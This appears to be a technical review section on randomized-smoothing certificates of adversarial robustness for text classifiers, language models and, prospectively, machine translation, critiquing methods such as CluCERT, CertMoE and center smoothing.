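Like BEAVER, randomized smoothing only runs the model, without passing bounds through its layers, but it addresses changes to the input. It makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the model on each one and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, whatever the model's size or design. Researchers have applied the method to large image classifiers and language models, but apparently never to a translation model.

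### How a vote gives a radius

Suppose a classifier sees copies of an input with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and a share p of the copies get the winning class. If someone moves the input by a distance ε, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst case is that all the copies with other answers lie behind a flat boundary, straight ahead in the direction of the move. Even then, the winning share is still at least

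Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. This stays above one half while ε is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the guarantee is tight, so vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

With p = 90%, the radius is 1.28σ. In practice, p must be estimated from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, then with 99% confidence p is at least about 87.5%, which gives a radius of 1.15σ. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius is only about 2.6σ. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that full certainty would take infinitely many samples, and that the certificate guarantees an unchanged answer, which may still be wrong.

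Model size hardly matters because this argument does not depend on the network's layers. A larger model only increases the compute needed for each run. However, the model has to give consistent answers on noisy inputs.

### Noise that hides words

For text, the usual noise is to mask words at random. If a masked copy hides every word that an attacker changed, it is identical to a masked copy of the original sentence and gets the same vote. Changing d words in a sentence of n words, of which each copy keeps s, can therefore alter at most this share of the votes:

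Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The answer is certified if p − Δ is above one half. For a 25-word sentence with two words kept per copy, Δ is 8% for one changed word and 37% for five, so the winner needs more than 58% of the votes in the first case and 87% in the second. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, 2023) reports certificates against any two changed words for over half of the SST2 sentences, and against any five for over half of the texts in AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics.

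Certifying even one arbitrary change requires hiding more than half of the words in each copy, because a changed word survives in a share s/n of the copies and the attacker might flip the predictions on all of those. A classifier can often still recognise a story's topic from the remaining words, but a translation model can't translate the hidden ones.

Deleting words instead of masking them extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions, because two versions of different lengths become identical once the words that differ are deleted. *RS-Del* (2023) used this to certify malware detectors. It reached 91% certified accuracy against edits of up to 128 bytes with about 1,000 runs of the model, whereas checking every variant would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable. These certificates suit typos better than masking certificates do, since a typo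 can change the number of tokens, but the model again has to work with most of its input missing.

### Smoothing large language models

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5 without access to its weights. A language model first shortens each input to its most important words. CluCERT then makes 1,000 copies with some words replaced by synonyms, groups them by meaning, keeps the largest group and takes a vote. The average certified radius is 1.58 words on SST2, 3.51 on AGNews and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For the maths problems, each vote is the model's numerical answer.

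These radii apply to the shortened inputs. Their proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the replacement words depend only on which positions are hidden. CluCERT replaces a word with a synonym of that word, so if an attacker changes "good" to "awful", the copies will contain synonyms of "awful". The copies then differ from those of the original input even where the changed word is hidden, so the published radii are unproven.

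*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing certificates on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few sub-networks, or experts, for each token. On SST2, attacks within the certified radius broke 33% to 39% of the certificates from two earlier methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to changes in which experts the model uses. Their own method, also called CertMoE, first tries to certify that the model's choice stays within a fixed pool of experts, then takes the smoothing vote using only that pool. On SST2, attacks broke at most 12% of its certificates, but it also certified far fewer inputs. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite with masking, the share of inputs certified fell from 89% to 44%. On AGNews, attacks still broke up to 17% of CertMoE's certificates.

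Switching experts can't be the cause, because the masking argument holds for any function of the text, including one that chooses its experts based on the text. The stated settings suggest a simpler explanation. Each copy hides only 20% of the words, so a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, and no vote share is high enough for a proof. The method produces certificates only because it multiplies Δ by a correction factor that it estimates from samples instead of bounding. CertMoE uses the same masking rate and also estimates its factors, so its certificates aren't proofs either, even though attacks break fewer of them.

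### Sentences rarely win a majority

Voting works only when answers repeat. If each word of a 25-word translation stayed the same in 97% of the noisy copies, independently of the other words, the complete translation would appear in only 47% of them, which is not a majority.

Speech recognition has the same problem. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* reports that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions. At the higher of two noise levels, a single run of the DeepSpeech2 model got 63% of the words wrong, and a vote over 100 whole transcriptions got 69% wrong. Aligning the transcriptions and voting on each word separately lowered the error rate to 50% with only 16 copies.

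Another option is to vote on meanings. Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to decide which answers are equivalent, so differently worded answers can count as one. Their guarantee tolerates errors by this model, provided its error rate is below one half and its errors only swap the two answers being compared. In translation, "beginnt" and "fängt … an" could then count as votes for the same result. But the certificate would depend on how accurately the second model identifies equivalent meanings, and someone would have to establish its error rate on noisy translations.

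### Bounding the distance between outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a distance between outputs, so no output has to repeat. It runs the model on noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns its centre.

The guarantee holds because two balls overlap. Suppose that, for every allowed change to the input, a ball of radius R around the original centre contains more than half of the noisy outputs. The smallest ball containing at least half of the changed input's noisy outputs then has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share an output, which is within R of each centre, so the centres are at most 2R apart. In practice, the method picks its centre from the sampled outputs, which may not include the best centre, so the limit rises to 3R.

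To find R, the method asks how many of the original input's noisy outputs the ball must contain so that a majority remains inside after the move. The required share is

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + 0.05) + ε/σ) + √(ln(1/0.005) / 2m),

where m is the number of samples, 0.05 is a safety margin, and the last term allows for sampling error.

This example uses a 25-word translation and measures distance by the number of words one must insert, delete or replace. Noise is added to the source's word vectors, and m is 10,000. The shares in the table are calculated from the formula, but the radii are invented.

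| Size of the input change | Share of noisy translations in the ball | Radius of the ball | Certified limit on the output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 75% | 3 words | 9 words |
| σ | 89% | 4 words | 12 words |
| 2σ | 99.95% | 12 words | 36 words |
| 3σ | over 100% | – | none |

In the second row, no source change of size σ can alter more than 12 words of the smoothed translation. That is almost half the sentence, and changing one word can turn 1,500 eggs into 15,000. The bound in the third row is not useful, because two 25-word sentences can never differ by more than 25 edits.

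A distance based on meaning would be more relevant, but the factor of 3 depends on the triangle inequality (going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly). Cosine distance, a common way to compare sentence vectors, satisfies only a weaker version, which raises the factor to 10. A typical distance of 0.1 would then give a limit of 1, the distance between unrelated sentences. The angle between the vectors does satisfy the inequality, so the factor stays at 3. A cosine distance of 0.1 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so the limit would be about 78 degrees, still close to the 90 degrees between unrelated sentences.

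Kumar and Goldstein mention language as a possible output, but all their experiments use images. For a face detector, they could typically guarantee that the box around a face would overlap the original box by at least 80%. Boxes are an easier case than sentences because a slightly shifted box is still a good answer.

### The certificate against profanity

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Profanity-Avoiding Training Framework for Seq2seq Models with Certified Robustness*, applied smoothing to a model with the same basic structure as an older translation system, a GRU encoder and decoder with attention. Its task was style transfer, here rewriting positive Yelp reviews as negative ones. (The abstract also mentions dialogue, but the paper gives results only for style transfer.)

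Training has two parts. The first adds noise to the encoder's output to produce variants of each sentence, then penalises the variant closest to any of 50 profane expressions. The second trains the decoder on encoder vectors shifted in the most damaging direction. The smoothed decoder averages its token probabilities over random noise on the encoder vector. If p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two most likely tokens at some step, the claimed radius is

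R = ½(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The certificate guarantees that this one token stays the same if the encoder's vector moves by less than R. It doesn't guarantee that the output is free of profanity, or that the token stays the same under any particular change of words. Covering a word change would also require bounding how far it can move the encoder's vector, which means bounding the GRU's arithmetic.

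The proof is also incomplete. To justify the certified radius, it must show that the smoothed probability changes no faster than a limit that depends on the probability itself, but it shows only that the rate is at most 1, which is too weak. The experiments also cast doubt on the radius, because 9% to 13% of successful attacks stayed within it.

The training helped as a practical defence. On the dataset with the least profanity, the Seq2Sick attack produced profanity in 94% of the ordinary model's outputs and 15% of the protected model's. When words on an expanded list of profanities were deleted instead, 44% of outputs still contained profanity. The protected model's BLEU score was 13.1, compared with 15.9 for the ordinary model, and its text was less fluent.

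### Voting on one token at a time

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* protects against changed training data, but its treatment of long outputs would also be useful for translation. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. One altered training example affects only one model, so it can move only one vote from the winner to a rival. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives k altered examples.

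For generated text, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to a shared prefix, then vote on the next. The fixed-prefix argument used for margins also applies here, so the certificate for a passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. Voting on whole phrases is faster because the models don't have to synchronize after every token, but the votes are split among more wordings as the phrases get longer.

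The certified passages are short. With 20 versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, an average of 6.1 tokens were guaranteed to stay the same after one altered example, and 0.5 after nine. The paper calls this property stability. A weaker property, validity, guarantees that the models will not follow a chosen harmful response, and it held for about 21 tokens against one altered example. In translation, validity would correspond to ruling out one particular wrong output.

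The voters could just as well be one translation model reading noisy copies of the source. Let pₜ be the share of copies for which the next token is yₜ after the prefix y₁…yₜ₋₁. By induction, the complete smoothed translation stays the same within

σ · minₜ Φ⁻¹(pₜ).

If pₜ is at least 90% at all 25 steps, the radius is 1.28σ, even if no whole sentence would win a majority of the votes. Once the output is known, a transformer decoder can score all 25 steps in one run per noisy copy, so the certificate takes about as many runs as one for a classifier. The confidence level must cover all the steps together, which requires only a slightly stricter limit at each step. A near tie between "beginnt" and "fängt" at a single step would still make the radius tiny.

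No smoothing certificate for translation appears to have been published. Work on robust translation has instead relied on training. For example, in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) trained a model on deliberately altered sentences. They gained 2.8 BLEU points on Chinese-English and 1.6 on English-German, but did not prove that the model was robust.

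The choice of noise is a bigger obstacle than the voting. Masking certifies against every possible replacement of a word, including 43 with 45, where the translation ought to change. Replacing each source word with a random synonym would alter the sentence less and come closer to the property people want. If synonyms formed separate groups, swapping a word for another in its group wouldn't change the distribution of noisy copies, so the smoothed translation would stay the same for any model. But real synonym groups overlap, and Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms connect "good" to "bad". A certificate would then depend on how much the distributions of noisy copies for the original and altered sentences overlap.

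### Guarantees for one fixed prompt

BEAVER and probabilistic model checking bound the probability of acceptable responses to a fixed prompt. For one source sentence, such a method might prove that at least 95% of the probability goes to translations with the correct number. That bound does not cover the same sentence with a typo, because the typo changes the probabilities at every step.

Both methods can be extended to many inputs, but the result is still a proportion. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. From a random sample of adversarial system prompts, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each model and task they tested. Spieker and colleagues similarly compute the share of inputs for which a property holds with a given probability. Even if a property held for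 99% of the perturbation set, that would not establish robustness, because an attacker could look for one of the remaining sentences.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, show why results for one prompt don't carry over to similar prompts. Their tool starts from one fixed text and follows only the most probable tokens at each step. Replacing words in the starting text with synonyms could significantly change the computed probabilities.

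### Is a smoothed model still the model people want?

Smoothing certifies a different model from the one people use, and the smoothed model is slower and often less accurate. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several negative results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. The extra computation is also considerable. CluCERT needs 1,000 copies per input, and the translation example above needs 10,000 for the certificate alone.

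People can use the smoothed model, and the certificate then covers the output they receive. The masked copies can run in parallel, and a service could reserve smoothing for texts where a mistake would be serious, as long as it returned the smoothed answer for those texts. A vote over masked copies doesn't certify the answer from a normal run, although the CertMoE paper presents its method as an optional check that leaves normal use of the model unchanged.

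Training on noisy data can also recover much of the accuracy. DeepSpeech2 gets 9.7% of words wrong on clean recordings. At the noise level that raised this error rate to 63%, training on noisy recordings lowered it to 16%, and word-by-word voting lowered it to 12%. The remaining loss of accuracy would be acceptable for some uses.

This reply is weaker for translation, because a masked word may be impossible to guess, whereas a listener can often make out a word through background noise. Larger models are better at guessing from context, but context cannot reveal whether a hidden number was 43 or 45. Synonym noise avoids this problem but still blurs the distinctions between near-synonyms that a good translator tries to preserve. Nobody appears to have measured translation quality at a noise level that certifies robustness to even one synonym swap.
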